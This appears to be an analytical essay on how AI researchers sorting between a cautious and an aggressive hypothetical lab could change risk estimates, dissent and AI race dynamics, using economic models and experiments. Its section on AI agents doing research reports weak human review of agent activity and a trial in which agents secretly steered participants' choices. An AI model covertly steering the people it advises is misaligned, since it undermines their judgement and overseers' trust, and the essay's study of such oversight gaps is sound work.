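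If a lab decides by something like a majority, its median estimate matters more than its average, and the gap between the two labs' medians grows with each move, from 25 points to 26.5 and then to 28. For the race, Ash's own figure may matter more than any gap, since a narrower gap is not very reassuring if both labs have become less worried.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared this process to a way of cooling a gas. Physicists hold atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. Yudkowsky applied the idea to a cult that had expected a flying saucer. One member walked out as soon as it failed to arrive. That person was probably a relative sceptic who had been restraining the others,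 so the group became more fanatical on average even though no one's faith had grown.

Yudkowsky adds that when a group loses its outliers, "someone else will become the oddball". At Ash, this is the 10% researcher, who is almost exactly at the lab's average at first. After the 30% researcher leaves, the 10% researcher is 5.25 points above the average, further from it than anybody else. Yudkowsky also thinks that a person who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement look reasonable. If so, the 10% researcher's view also looks somewhat less reasonable after the 30% researcher leaves.

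Retention bonuses, unvested shares and non-compete terms act like the trap's walls by making it costly to leave a lab. They may keep some dissenters there, but people who stay for the money may not continue to dissent.

Yudkowsky's evidence is a handful of anecdotes, including a mailing list that shifted leftward after its libertarians quit or stopped posting. The essay's premise that cults seem to emerge from failed prophecies with stronger beliefs may be partly mistaken. A reader's comment under the essay quotes a 2011 Slate article reporting that most of the other groups in follow-up studies made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The arithmetic works for any group that loses its outliers, but only data can show how often outliers are the ones who leave.

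### Learning from colleagues and from work

Departures alone cannot take Ash's average risk estimate below 2%, the lowest anyone there holds, so it can fall below that only if people change their minds.

Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, study people who repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their contacts' opinions. The more people talk to others like themselves, the longer the whole population takes to agree. Having more contacts does not speed up agreement if the mix of contacts stays the same.

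In the earlier example with 100 researchers at each lab, sorting left average risk estimates of 2.8% at Ash and 22% at Birch. If researchers give a tenth of the weight to opinions from the other lab, the gap halves in about three rounds of conversation. If they give those opinions a hundredth of the weight, it takes about 34 rounds. Conversation never widens the gap in this model, because an average cannot be more extreme than the opinions that go into it. Ash's least worried researchers would become more worried, moving from 1% towards the lab's average. Sorting only delays agreement in this model, but experiments on group discussion suggest that real groups of like-minded people can become more extreme than their members were.

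The model also leaves out new evidence, and a lab's managers strongly influence what evidence their staff see. In the last of Van den Steen's explanations for shared beliefs, which he calls manager-directed joint learning, managers decide what the firm tries and employees learn together from the results.

Suppose two researchers, one at Ash and one at Birch, both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Ash's researcher works on products and sees three launches go smoothly, each half as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's estimate falls to 1.4%. Birch's researcher runs safety tests and gets three alarming results, each twice as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe, so the estimate rises to 47%. Both have reasoned correctly from what they saw. If they shared their evidence, it would cancel out and both would return to 10%.

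Labs' estimates can diverge this way even if no one changes labs, and the estimates of Ash's staff can fall below the lowest one any of them started with. This happens only while the evidence stays inside each lab and the researchers forget that their managers chose what they would see. Publishing the test results would undo much of the effect.

### When people would rather not know

The researchers in that example judge their evidence fairly, but *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who have a reason not to. They work on a joint project and all receive the same bad news about it. Each can accept the news and stop putting in effort, or ignore it and keep looking forward to success. Ignoring the news is pleasant in the meantime but leads to bad decisions.

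Whether each person prefers to face bad news or deny it depends on what their colleagues do. If the project is still worth pursuing after the bad news, colleagues who ignore the news and carry on benefit everyone. This makes the truth easier to face, so one person's denial discourages denial in others. If carrying on does damage, each colleague in denial makes the future look worse and the truth harder to face, so denial spreads. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

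The condition for this depends on four numbers. Let q be the chance that the news will be good, H the value of the project if it is, L the loss from carrying on if it isn't, and d the share of each person's payoff that depends on what their colleagues do. A group can settle into either general realism or general denial, for some strengths of the wish to stay hopeful, when

d > (1 − q)(1 + H/L).

If there is a 90% chance of good news, with a gain of 1 or a loss of 0.5, a group can settle into either realism or denial only when colleagues' actions determine more than 30% of each person's payoff. With a loss of 5, the threshold falls to 12%, so a bigger downside makes it easier for both outcomes to exist. A bigger downside can also lead people to abandon denial, because their own mistakes hurt them more. But Bénabou finds that if people's fates are tied closely enough, worse news can push a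 previously realistic group into denial.

Bénabou expects collective denial most where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster, which is close to how many researchers describe AI. He also expects it where people have few ways out. AI researchers can change jobs easily, which should make denial less likely, but changing jobs would not protect them from a catastrophe that harmed everybody. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a problem so large that individuals depend on other people's judgement.

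Owning shares in an employer also ties people to it. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's stock. Most never sold, although they could have at almost any time before the company collapsed.

Everyone in Bénabou's basic model starts out the same, so it does not deal with sorting directly. But the model has a tipping point between general realism and general denial. If the worried researchers who leave Ash are also the ones most willing to face bad news, their departure could tip the rest into denial. Ash's estimate would then fall further than it would from losing their estimates alone. Denial could also occur at Birch, where staff could accept that AI is dangerous while denying that their own lab adds to the danger.

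Most of the evidence for the model comes from case studies of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of wishful thinking across a whole firm. One study he cites comes fairly close. It found that at the peak of the American housing bubble, mid-level managers in mortgage securitisation were more likely to buy a house than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, so they seem to have believed in the housing market themselves.

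### Whether a lab acts on its staff's estimates

Ash's average risk estimate fell from 9.8% to 3% when two people left. If its chief executive had been acting on an estimate of 2% all along, the lab might carry on as before. The departures would then result from the lab's aggressiveness but add little to it. Bénabou's model suggests that managers' decisions affect their staff more than the reverse, so subordinates tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial. Van den Steen likewise finds that a manager's beliefs shape the firm's culture, which can then survive staff turnover.

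Still, even a chief executive who ignores the staff's average estimate relies on them for information. If the researcher whose estimate was 30% designed the most demanding safety tests, Ash's managers lose those tests as well as the researcher's opinion. They may also lose a reason to compromise, as in Besley and Ghatak's example, where managers compromise only with workers who disagree with them.

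A lab's norms can also hide what its staff think. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse why people enforce norms that go against their own beliefs, and how an organisation's norms can drift away from what its members think. They find this more likely in attractive organisations, which frontier labs surely are. Colleagues at Ash might discourage talk of catastrophe while many of them privately worry about it. An outsider would then overestimate how sorted the labs were, and the staff at Birch might too.

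### What a public accident would do

A serious accident would push every lab's estimate in the same direction, but it could widen the gap between them. Suppose each lab's average behaves like one person's estimate, with Ash starting at 3% and Birch at 26%. If both agree that the accident was four times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't, Ash rises to 11% and Birch to 58%, and the gap doubles from 23 points to 47. Alarming evidence would have to be overwhelming to close the gap. Even an accident 100 times as likely would take them to 76% and 97%, still 22 points apart. Reassuring news as strong as the first accident would take them to 0.8% and 8%, narrowing the gap to about 7 points.

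A wider gap between the labs' estimates might not make the race worse in this case. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can sustain pacing once the danger is high enough, so the outcome depends on whether the less worried lab's estimate reaches that range. An accident that raised Ash's estimate from 3% to 11% might be enough, even if Birch's had risen much more. This assumes that Ash's staff take the accident seriously, but if Bénabou is right, a group in denial may explain it away.

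### Advantages of like-minded teams

Agreement saves time. Yudkowsky cites the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought a science makes real progress only once its practitioners stop trying to make their work accessible to outsiders. *Set in Stone*, a study of corporate culture, cites work by Van den Steen and others on other benefits of shared beliefs, including more delegation, less monitoring and more effort. Birch's staff might therefore get more safety research done together than they would as minorities in several labs, since they would not have to keep arguing that the problem exists.

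Jackson and Chung report that workforce diversity can increase conflict and staff turnover, but that researchers have also linked it to more innovation and better strategic decisions. Their evidence is mostly about age, sex, education and similar traits, so it is only a rough guide to teams whose members disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Sorted labs might also explore a wider range of safety methods. Birch could look for ways to prove a model safe before release while Ash improved its monitoring of models already in use, and the industry would learn from both. If each lab had a mix of views, they might all pursue whatever compromise their staff could accept. But Birch's methods would reduce the risk Ash poses to everyone only if Ash adopted them, and Ash's staff would be the least convinced that they needed to. Where one reckless lab is enough to cause a disaster, as in the unilateralist's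 curse, differences in how careful labs are are themselves dangerous.

Besley and Ghatak concede that their view of competition may be too optimistic. In a footnote on schools, they say that a society whose schools pursue different missions could become fragmented and find it harder to solve problems that require people to act together. Getting AI labs to agree to slow down is a problem of this kind.

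## Models of how staff restrain a lab

Staff can restrain a lab even if its chief executive ignores their beliefs about risk, because the chief executive still needs them to do the work. How much they can restrain it depends on how many would object and how hard it would be to do the work without them.

### Exit, voice and who leaves first

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman asked how a firm or public service that is getting worse can recover. Its customers or members can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Economists mostly trusted exit, since a firm that loses customers has a reason to improve. Hirschman came to doubt this after seeing Nigeria's state railway stay inefficient despite competition from trucks. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to trucks. Their leaving put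 little pressure on the railway's managers, because the government covered the losses.

When a product's price rises, the buyers who were least keen on it leave first, but when its quality falls and a better alternative exists, the first to leave are often those who care most about quality. Similarly, if Ash, the more aggressive of the two hypothetical labs, cut its safety testing, it would tend to lose the researchers most likely to fight for that testing, provided that Birch, the more cautious lab, had jobs for them.

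One departure can also silence people who stay. Suppose ten researchers at Ash would sign a letter against a launch, but nine of them want company. The boldest would sign alone, the next once one colleague had signed, the next once two had, and so on. All ten sign. If the boldest has already moved to Birch, nobody signs, although nine of the ten objectors still work at Ash. (The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one does not.)

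Hirschman argued that voice works best when leaving is possible but not too easy, because managers take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. Leonard Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, criticises recent work that treats easy exit as the only source of power, and argues that people with limited chances to leave are more likely to organise and speak up together. If that is right, researchers may keep objecting even when bonuses and non-compete terms hold them at a lab.

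Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested a related idea on airline passengers. In their model, customers complain because they expect the firm to respond in order to keep their business, and a response is more likely in concentrated markets. Passengers tweeted more at major US airlines when service got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Frontier AI is also concentrated, and labs have strong reasons to keep their researchers, so conditions for voice look fairly good. But an airline can settle most complaints cheaply, while a researcher who objects to a launch is asking the lab to give up something it may badly want.

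Unlike a shipper who escapes bad railways by switching to trucks, a researcher who leaves Ash is still exposed to any disaster Ash causes. Hirschman saw that people who cannot fully escape an organisation's harm have a reason to stay and argue. He also saw that they can become trapped, because as the organisation gets worse, they grow surer that only their presence is preventing something worse still. They then never leave, and their managers stop fearing that they will. One of his examples was the American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign over it.

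In a later essay, Hirschman revised his assumption that voice is always a burden to the person using it. The protests after the 1970 invasion of Cambodia and the shooting of students at Kent State University had reminded him that people sometimes value protest for its own sake. Some worried researchers may therefore keep objecting at Ash longer than their chances of success would justify.

### Why a manager might need people who disagree

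Staff can restrain a manager without complaining. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation of two people. One has information and chooses a project, and the other, who may lack that information, carries it out. Each prefers some projects to others whatever the evidence shows. Dissent in this model is the difference between their preferences.

A simplified example shows how dissent can help. Ash's manager can launch a model now or delay it for repairs. Only the manager sees the evidence, which favours each option half the time. If the staff work hard, the option that the evidence favours succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. If they don't, the project fails. The manager values a successful launch at 1 and a successful delayed release at 0.5. Like-minded staff share these values, and dissenting staff reverse them. The staff's dislike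 of hard work is a random amount between 0 and 1, so the chance that they work hard equals the benefit they expect from it.

| | Like-minded staff | Dissenting staff |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's choice | Always launches | Follows the evidence |
| Chance that staff work hard on a launch | 70% | 45% |
| Chance that staff work hard on a delayed release | No delays occur | 90% |
| Overall chance of success | 49% | 61% |

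With like-minded staff, a manager who launches against the evidence has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35. Delaying yields only about 0.2, because the staff would put little effort into repairs, so the manager launches. With dissenting staff, launching against the evidence yields about 0.23 and delaying yields about 0.41, so the manager delays.

Landier and colleagues find that dissent makes managers use the evidence and makes their choices credible, and both benefits appear here. Like-minded staff know that their manager would have launched whatever the evidence, so they learn nothing from a launch and give it an average 70% chance of success. Dissenting staff know that their manager launches only when the evidence is good. But dissent also lowers motivation, since dissenting staff work hard on only 45% of launches.

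Dissent is worth this drawback when a wrong choice does enough damage. If the option that the evidence opposed would still succeed 80% of the time, like-minded staff would succeed 72% of the time and staff with dissenters 61%. The two groups do equally well when that option would succeed about 66% of the time. Deciding whether to launch a possibly dangerous model looks like a case where the evidence matters a lot.

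The manager in Ash's model would still rather have like-minded staff. In the main example, the manager's expected payoff is 0.49 with like-minded staff and about 0.41 with dissenters. The project succeeds less often with like-minded staff, but the manager does better because it is always the manager's favourite project. Owners who cared only about success would want some dissenters, but managers usually do the hiring.

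Birch could make the opposite mistake, because a cautious manager with cautious staff might delay every model, whatever the evidence. Birch would bear most of the losses from unnecessary delays, while other people would share the harm from an unsafe launch at Ash. The example also counts only success for the lab. If a launch would make money while endangering everyone else, evidence of its success gives the manager no reason to stop, so the staff's reluctance is the only reason to do so.

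### Warnings, refusals and threats to leave

A warning restrains managers by giving them new information. One person can provide it, but its effect depends on who that person is. Suppose one launch in ten is dangerous. A very worried researcher objects to 90% of dangerous launches and 60% of safe ones, so an objection raises the chance of danger only to 14%. An unworried researcher objects to 50% of dangerous launches and 5% of safe ones, so an objection raises it to 53%. Ash's remaining staff could therefore be persuasive when they objected, but they would miss half of the dangerous launches. Hirschman noticed the worried researcher's problem among officials who opposed the Vietnam War, whose colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

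If a manager already knows the risk and accepts it, a warning will not stop them, but refusing to work can, because it takes away labour that the launch needs. Staff who refuse also stay in the lab, where they can refuse again. A single refusal seldom matters, since managers can give the work to somebody else, so refusing usually works only if many staff do it.

A researcher's threat to leave puts more than one project at stake, because the lab would lose all the work the researcher might do there later. Suppose Ash's managers value a launch at 100 and count each departure as a loss of 4, and 30 researchers would resign over the launch. The total loss would be 120, so the managers do not launch. If ten of the 30 have already left over smaller disputes, the remaining 20 resignations would be a loss of only 80, and the launch goes ahead. Birch makes the threat more believable by offering jobs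 to Ash's staff, but each researcher who accepts one leaves fewer at Ash who can threaten to resign.

Recruitment can restrain a lab even after the critics on its staff have gone. People who have never worked at Ash may refuse to join or ask for more money to do so, and Ash's managers cannot fire them.

Staff at real labs have pushed back against military contracts and pressed executives into setting up new oversight bodies, according to the Brookings essay. The essay argues that a few committed employees can influence development because making anything new takes many people, but that they have to act to use this power.

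### How many people a launch needs

Suppose that two labs, Ash and Birch, each employ 100 researchers, and that half of the 200 would refuse to work on a risky launch. Managers at both labs want to launch. If the refusers are split evenly, each lab has 50 willing researchers. If researchers sort fully, Ash has 100 willing researchers and Birch has none.

| Willing researchers needed | Mixed labs | Sorted labs |
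|---|---|---|
| 60 | Neither lab launches | Ash launches, Birch does not |
| 40 | Both labs launch | Ash launches, Birch does not |

If a launch needs more than half of a lab's staff, refusers can stop both labs when they are spread across them, but sorting into one lab removes their veto over the other. If a launch needs half the staff or fewer, refusers can stop a lab only by gathering in it.

Partial sorting can have these effects too. If ten refusers at Ash swapped places with ten willing researchers from Birch, Ash would have 60 willing staff, enough to launch in the first case. In the second case, Birch would still have the 40 willing staff it needed to launch, but one more swap would prevent the launch.

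A real lab could probably staff most launches with fewer than half its researchers, since managers can pick a willing team and give everyone else other work. Refusers in mixed labs would then be unable to block a launch, which is a reason for them to gather in one lab. The need for specialists is a reason to spread them out. Suppose a launch needs the five people who know how to run a particular training system, and nobody can replace them in time. In a mixed lab, the chance that all five are willing is about 3%. After sorting, everyone at Ash is willing, so the chance is 100%. Whether refusers do more good spread out or together therefore depends partly on how quickly managers can replace a specialist.

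This would work only if most researchers were quite worried. In the earlier example, 40 of the 200 researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 40%. If only those 40 refused, each mixed lab would have 80 researchers willing to work on the launch. If all the refusers moved to Birch, it would still have 60 willing researchers. Both labs could launch in either case.

### One launch or two

The number of labs that launch matters less if one launch is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each launch independently has a 10% chance of causing one, so two launches carry a 19% risk. When a launch needs 60 people, sorting raises the total risk from zero to 10%. When it needs 40, sorting lowers the risk from 19% to 10%. If both cases are equally likely, sorting slightly raises the average risk, from 9.5% to 10%.

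The risks may not be independent, because labs use similar methods and could make the same mistake. If both labs use a technique that has a 10% chance of being disastrous whoever launches it, a second launch adds no risk. Sorting still raises the risk from zero to 10% in the first case, but it no longer lowers the risk in the second. Averaged over the two cases, the risk is 5% with mixed labs and 10% with sorted labs. Stopping only one lab therefore helps less when the labs' systems are more similar.

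Slowing one lab still helps if its system would have added a separate danger, or if every month of fast work at any lab makes disaster more likely. Gan's model assumes the second, so one careful lab out of three still reduced the risk. A halt at Birch can also make Ash more careful, because in the extended Armstrong model a leader can take more precautions when its rival's staff would refuse to try to catch up.

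### Paying for an aggressive reputation

Sorting may also weaken an aggressive lab. Researchers who dislike Ash's attitude to risk may want higher pay to work there, as experiments on pay and employers' missions suggest, and some will refuse at any salary. Ash would then have to spend more on staff or develop its models more slowly.

How much this costs Ash depends on how many researchers it needs. Suppose all 200 are equally skilled and earn $1 million a year, but the 100 worried ones would work at Ash only for $1.2 million. If Ash needs 100 people, it can hire the unworried ones and pay nothing extra. If it needs 130, it must attract 30 worried researchers. Paying everyone the same would then raise its wage bill from $100 million to $156 million, an increase of almost $1.9 million per additional person. If Ash could pay the higher wage only to the worried recruits, each would cost $1.2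 million. Sorting therefore spares Ash the cost of its reputation until it has hired all the unworried researchers. Ash would have to pay more sooner if the few specialists it could not do without were among the worried.

Birch could gain enough talent to lead the race. The extended Armstrong model gave a 65% risk of disaster when Birch led Ash by 0.3. If new recruits widened Birch's lead to 0.5, it could take many more precautions, and the risk would fall to 25%. A Birch lead of more than about 0.43 would be safer than an Ash lead of 0.3, which gave a 40% risk.

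But if Birch starts behind, it has to pass through a close race to get ahead. As it cuts Ash's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the risk rises from 40% to 80%. Once Birch is ahead by 0.1, the risk is 90%. A flow of talent to the cautious lab is therefore most useful when it is large and fast, and may do harm if it only brings the two labs level.

The Brookings essay argues that companies founded by people who left over safety also put pressure on the labs their founders left, and show that different approaches are workable. It disputes the assumption that powerful employees slow a company down, since companies in other industries have become more competitive by sharing power with their staff. If so, Ash's managers might lose some speed by driving out their critics.

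### When AI does the research

AI systems now do much of the work that researchers could once refuse to do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) tracks how companies pass their research and development to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little help. Claude models write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the work.

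Suppose agents reduce the staff needed for a launch in proportion to the share of the work they lead. If agents led 26% of the work, a launch that needed 60 willing researchers would need 45. Each mixed lab has 50, so both could launch. Their staff would have lost their veto once agents led a sixth of the work. After sorting, Birch's staff would keep their veto longer because none of them are willing, but they would lose it once a launch needed no staff. Birch would then hold back only if its managers wanted to.

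Agents also weaken the threat to leave, because labs can spend money on them instead of on staff. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, or about $150,000 over a working year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic project in which nine agents worked on a safety research problem for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The extra $200,000 a year that a worried recruit demanded from Ash in the pay example would pay for 11 such projects. Agents are particularly well suited to problems with a measurable score, so the comparison probably overstates how well they would do on other safety research. Still, if Ash's managers wanted the work done, they could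 use agents to replace some of the safety research the lab lost when its worried staff left.

Warnings become harder to give because researchers know less about what their lab is doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that companies might employ fewer researchers, and that those who remain could lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice errors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that researchers are already losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven work, and that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. They also cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.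 Even a researcher with the formal power to block a launch may therefore end up following an agent's advice.

People still choose the general direction of research, and senior staff approve large training runs and releases. For now, the few people who make these decisions may have more power to delay, because so much work waits for them. Claude's sessions at Anthropic spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. But every delay gives the company another reason to automate the decision, and agents are getting better at research judgement. In The Next Web's account of an Anthropic experiment, Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points was as good as the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. The people who still make these decisions are also senior, and Van den Steen's model predicts that senior staff will agree most with their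 managers.

Some figures make automation look more advanced than it is. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 agent workdays for every human workday in November 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained, when the figure was 3.1, that it measures how long agents run, often several at once, and is a poor guide to how much they achieve. METR, an independent evaluator that examined Anthropic from August to October 2026, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Globaia's summary of the assessment attributes most of the increase to AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

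Researchers therefore still had some leverage in late 2026, but it may not last long. The Brookings essay, from early 2025, predicted that the power of AI talent would only grow as the technology became more powerful. But Pistillo and colleagues report that frontier companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, after which AI would develop its successors without human direction or approval. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions, but has not said which ones. Staff who want a say in which decisions the rule covers have more bargaining power while the company still needs them to build its models.

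## Experiments and field studies of sorting and like-minded groups

Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers to labs and measured the effect on the AI race. The causal evidence comes from experimental job markets, Brazilian firms, American private equity, discussion groups in Colorado and simple games that simulate a race. Each covers one step of the argument, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in an AI lab because the settings differ.

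### Who takes work that others refuse

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, the economists Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024) built small job markets in a Zurich laboratory to see who accepts work that most people consider wrong. They first measured scruples with a dice game. Each of 240 participants saw a die roll in private and reported a number, and higher numbers paid more. A lie could take money from another player and deprive a UNICEF fund of one child's malaria treatment. About 28% lied for gain at least once.

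Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for jobs writing advice to a stranger. In some markets the job was to give honest advice, and in others it was to recommend the one option out of ten that would lose the stranger's reward and a malaria treatment, while claiming that it would save the most children. In these harmful markets, liars got work in 76% of rounds and everyone else in 50%. When the job was honest, the two groups did equally well. The harmful job also paid about 2.6 francs more per round than the honest one, whose wage settled near 2.9 francs. Neither gap shrank as participants gained experience, although those who refused the harmful job could see what the others were earning.

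A gap of 26 points changes the makeup of a workforce only modestly. Liars made up 28% of participants, and at these rates they would make up about 37% of the people in harmful jobs. If worried researchers made up 20% of the field and avoided Ash, the aggressive lab, to the same degree, they would still be 14% of its staff. For their share to shrink to 3%, as in the earlier example, hiring and departures would also have to reduce it.

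A second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether scrupulous people would take a bad job to do it less badly. The harmful job involved sending Americans a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Refusing the job did not prevent the harm, because simulated workers filled any vacancy. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.2 francs to move a smaller sum, which the simulated workers never did. Someone who cared only about the outcome would therefore have applied. A similar job helped the gun-safety charity in a second set of markets and affected nobody in a third.

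| Job | Rounds in which liars got work | Rounds in which others got work |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Beneficial | 64.1% | 59.4% |
| Neutral | 66.5% | 59.0% |

Only the gap in the first row is statistically significant. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people avoid such work mostly because they dislike being involved in it, regardless of the difference they could make. Worried researchers may likewise stay away from Ash even if they would do more good inside. Mark Xu suspected this of some people who pass over Google DeepMind.

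The people who stayed away were the most likely to limit the damage. Across the harmful and beneficial jobs, liars paid the 0.2 francs in 16% of cases and everyone else in 40%. But people in harmful jobs paid it about twice as often as people in beneficial ones (34% against 17%), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The harmful job's higher wages account for part of the difference, and some workers may have been making amends. So an aggressive lab's staff might still take some care, even against their own interests. In the experiment, though, each worker chose in private and nobody could overrule them, whereas a researcher at Ash who wants to delay a launch has to persuade a manager.

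Wages outside the laboratory fit the same pattern. In Swiss survey data for 2010 to 2016, industries that the public rates one standard deviation more immoral pay about 9% more, after allowing for differences between workers, jobs and industries. Other ways of choosing and rating the industries give 7% and 15%. These are correlations, and something else about weapons or tobacco firms could explain them. For a case closer to AI, Schneider and colleagues cite a report that Facebook struggled to hire top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data.

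Most participants in these experiments agreed on which job was unethical. Only 12% thought it ethical to take money from the gun-safety charity and give it to the National Rifle Association. AI researchers disagree about which jobs are unethical. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can work at Ash with a clear conscience and needs no extra pay. Researchers might therefore sort more thoroughly than the participants did, and at less expense to Ash.

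In experimental markets run by the economist Jeffrey Carpenter and co-authors, riskier firms had to pay significantly higher wages. Once workers could change firms, they sorted by their attitude to risk and the premium shrank. Those workers could escape a danger by avoiding the firm, but researchers who avoid Ash don't escape the danger it poses, so their only reasons to stay away are conscience and reputation. Schneider and colleagues' second experiment suggests that these reasons can be enough.

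In the first Zurich experiment, about a fifth of the people who had not lied for gain never applied for the harmful job, though they could have asked for up to 50 francs a round. Nobody has tested whether people would still refuse harmful work at the salaries top AI researchers earn.

### Owners who hire their own side

Employers also sort, and the most detailed evidence concerns party politics in Brazil. In *Politics at Work*, Colonnelli, Pinho Neto and Teso (2025) found that business owners are considerably more likely to employ members of their own party. In a 2022 draft covering 2002 to 2019, Colonnelli and colleagues reported that owners and workers matched more by party than by gender or race, and that matching by party had grown while matching by gender and race had declined.

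Some of this matching happens because people's political and social circles overlap. To isolate owners' preferences, the researchers asked owners to rate invented CVs containing political signals. All else equal, owners preferred workers from their own party. In an earlier version of the study, Teso, Colonnelli and Pinho Neto attributed the matching mainly to these preferences, and much less to workers wanting colleagues who shared their politics.

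Managers at AI labs might therefore sort researchers by belief even if no researcher chose a lab for its attitude to risk. An outsider could easily mistake this for researchers sorting themselves.

The Brazilian results fit less well with the idea that sorting makes a lab faster. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary, *Politics at Work*, reports that workers from the owner's party earned more and were promoted faster despite being less qualified, and that firms with more political matching grew less than comparable firms. Besley and Ghatak's model predicts the opposite, but belonging to a party is different from believing in a firm's mission, and a struggling owner may turn to people they trust. The finding is still a reason to doubt that Ash would speed up by hiring people who agree with its managers. The faster promotions fit Van den Steen's prediction that agreement is greatest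 among a firm's key employees.

AI labs might be less choosy about applicants' beliefs than Brazilian owners are about party, because specialists are scarce. An owner who turns down an accountant from a rival party can find another, but a lab that turns down a specialist who is worried about AI risk may not. Professional norms probably have the opposite effect, since few employers would openly defend hiring by party, while a lab can ask applicants what they think of AI risk and present it as a question about its mission.

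### Misfits who leave and misfits who stay

Bermiss and McDonald (2018), in *Ideological Misfit?*, followed more than 40,000 investment professionals in American private equity for ten years. They used political donations to compare each person's politics with those of the rest of the firm, and expected people who didn't fit in to be more likely to leave. Conservatives in more liberal firms did leave more often, but liberals in more conservative firms did not. Bermiss says in Texas McCombs' *Political Misfits in the Workplace* that being a misfit made those liberals less likely to leave.

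In follow-up interviews, some misfits said they stayed to voice objections that nobody else would raise. Some thought they could change their colleagues' minds. Hirschman had noticed the same motive among dissenting officials. The misfits who did leave tended to join firms closer to their own politics, as the sorting argument requires.

The private equity evidence doesn't show whether worried AI researchers would behave more like the liberals or the conservatives. If they behave like the liberals and unworried researchers behave like the conservatives, Birch, the cautious lab, would lose its unworried researchers, while Ash, the aggressive lab, would keep its worried ones. Sorting would then widen the gap between the labs' average risk estimates without reducing dissent at Ash. If it is the other way round, Ash would lose its dissenters and Birch would keep its own.

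Mendoza College of Business' *Directors who disagree politically with an incoming CEO are more likely to leave* describes a study in which political disagreement with a new chief executive increased directors' departures much more than agreement reduced them. If researchers react similarly, a lab may sort faster after a change of leadership than at other times. Directors are a special case, however, because they work closely with the chief executive and can usually afford to resign.

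A private-equity analyst can disagree with colleagues about taxes and still agree with them about which companies to buy. An AI researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe affects the work itself, so a researcher who disagrees with colleagues about that risk probably has a harder time than the analyst. But AI researchers usually have more to lose by leaving.

### Talking to people who agree

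Sorting would do more damage if like-minded colleagues also pushed one another toward more extreme views. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative on all three issues, so the gap between the cities' groups had widened without anyone changing groups.

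This could not happen in Golub and Jackson's model, where people only average one another's opinions. A common explanation is that members of a group leaning one way hear more arguments for that side, including some that are new to each of them. At Ash, researchers who all put the danger at 1% or 2% might each know a different reason for thinking it small, and after sharing these reasons they might put it below 1%.

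The sample was small, and the members of each group all came from one city, so the experiment cannot show how mixed groups would have moved. A larger experiment suggests that like-mindedness is not the only thing that shifts a group. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. After discussion, the juries awarded systematically more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that favours arguments for higher awards.

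If arguments about AI risk have a similar asymmetry, discussion might move every lab's estimate in the same direction. People who give vivid accounts of disaster might win most arguments, which would raise estimates at both Ash and Birch, or people who ask for proof might usually win, which would lower them. Either way, the gap between labs would depend on how discussion shifts estimates as well as on who works at each lab.

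In the earlier example, sorting left Ash with an average risk estimate of 2.8% and Birch with 22%. Ash's average can fall by less than three points, because an estimate can't go below zero, while Birch's could double. If opinions at both labs became more extreme, the main effect might therefore be that Birch became much more worried. That might make Birch more careful, but it would do little to protect anyone from Ash.

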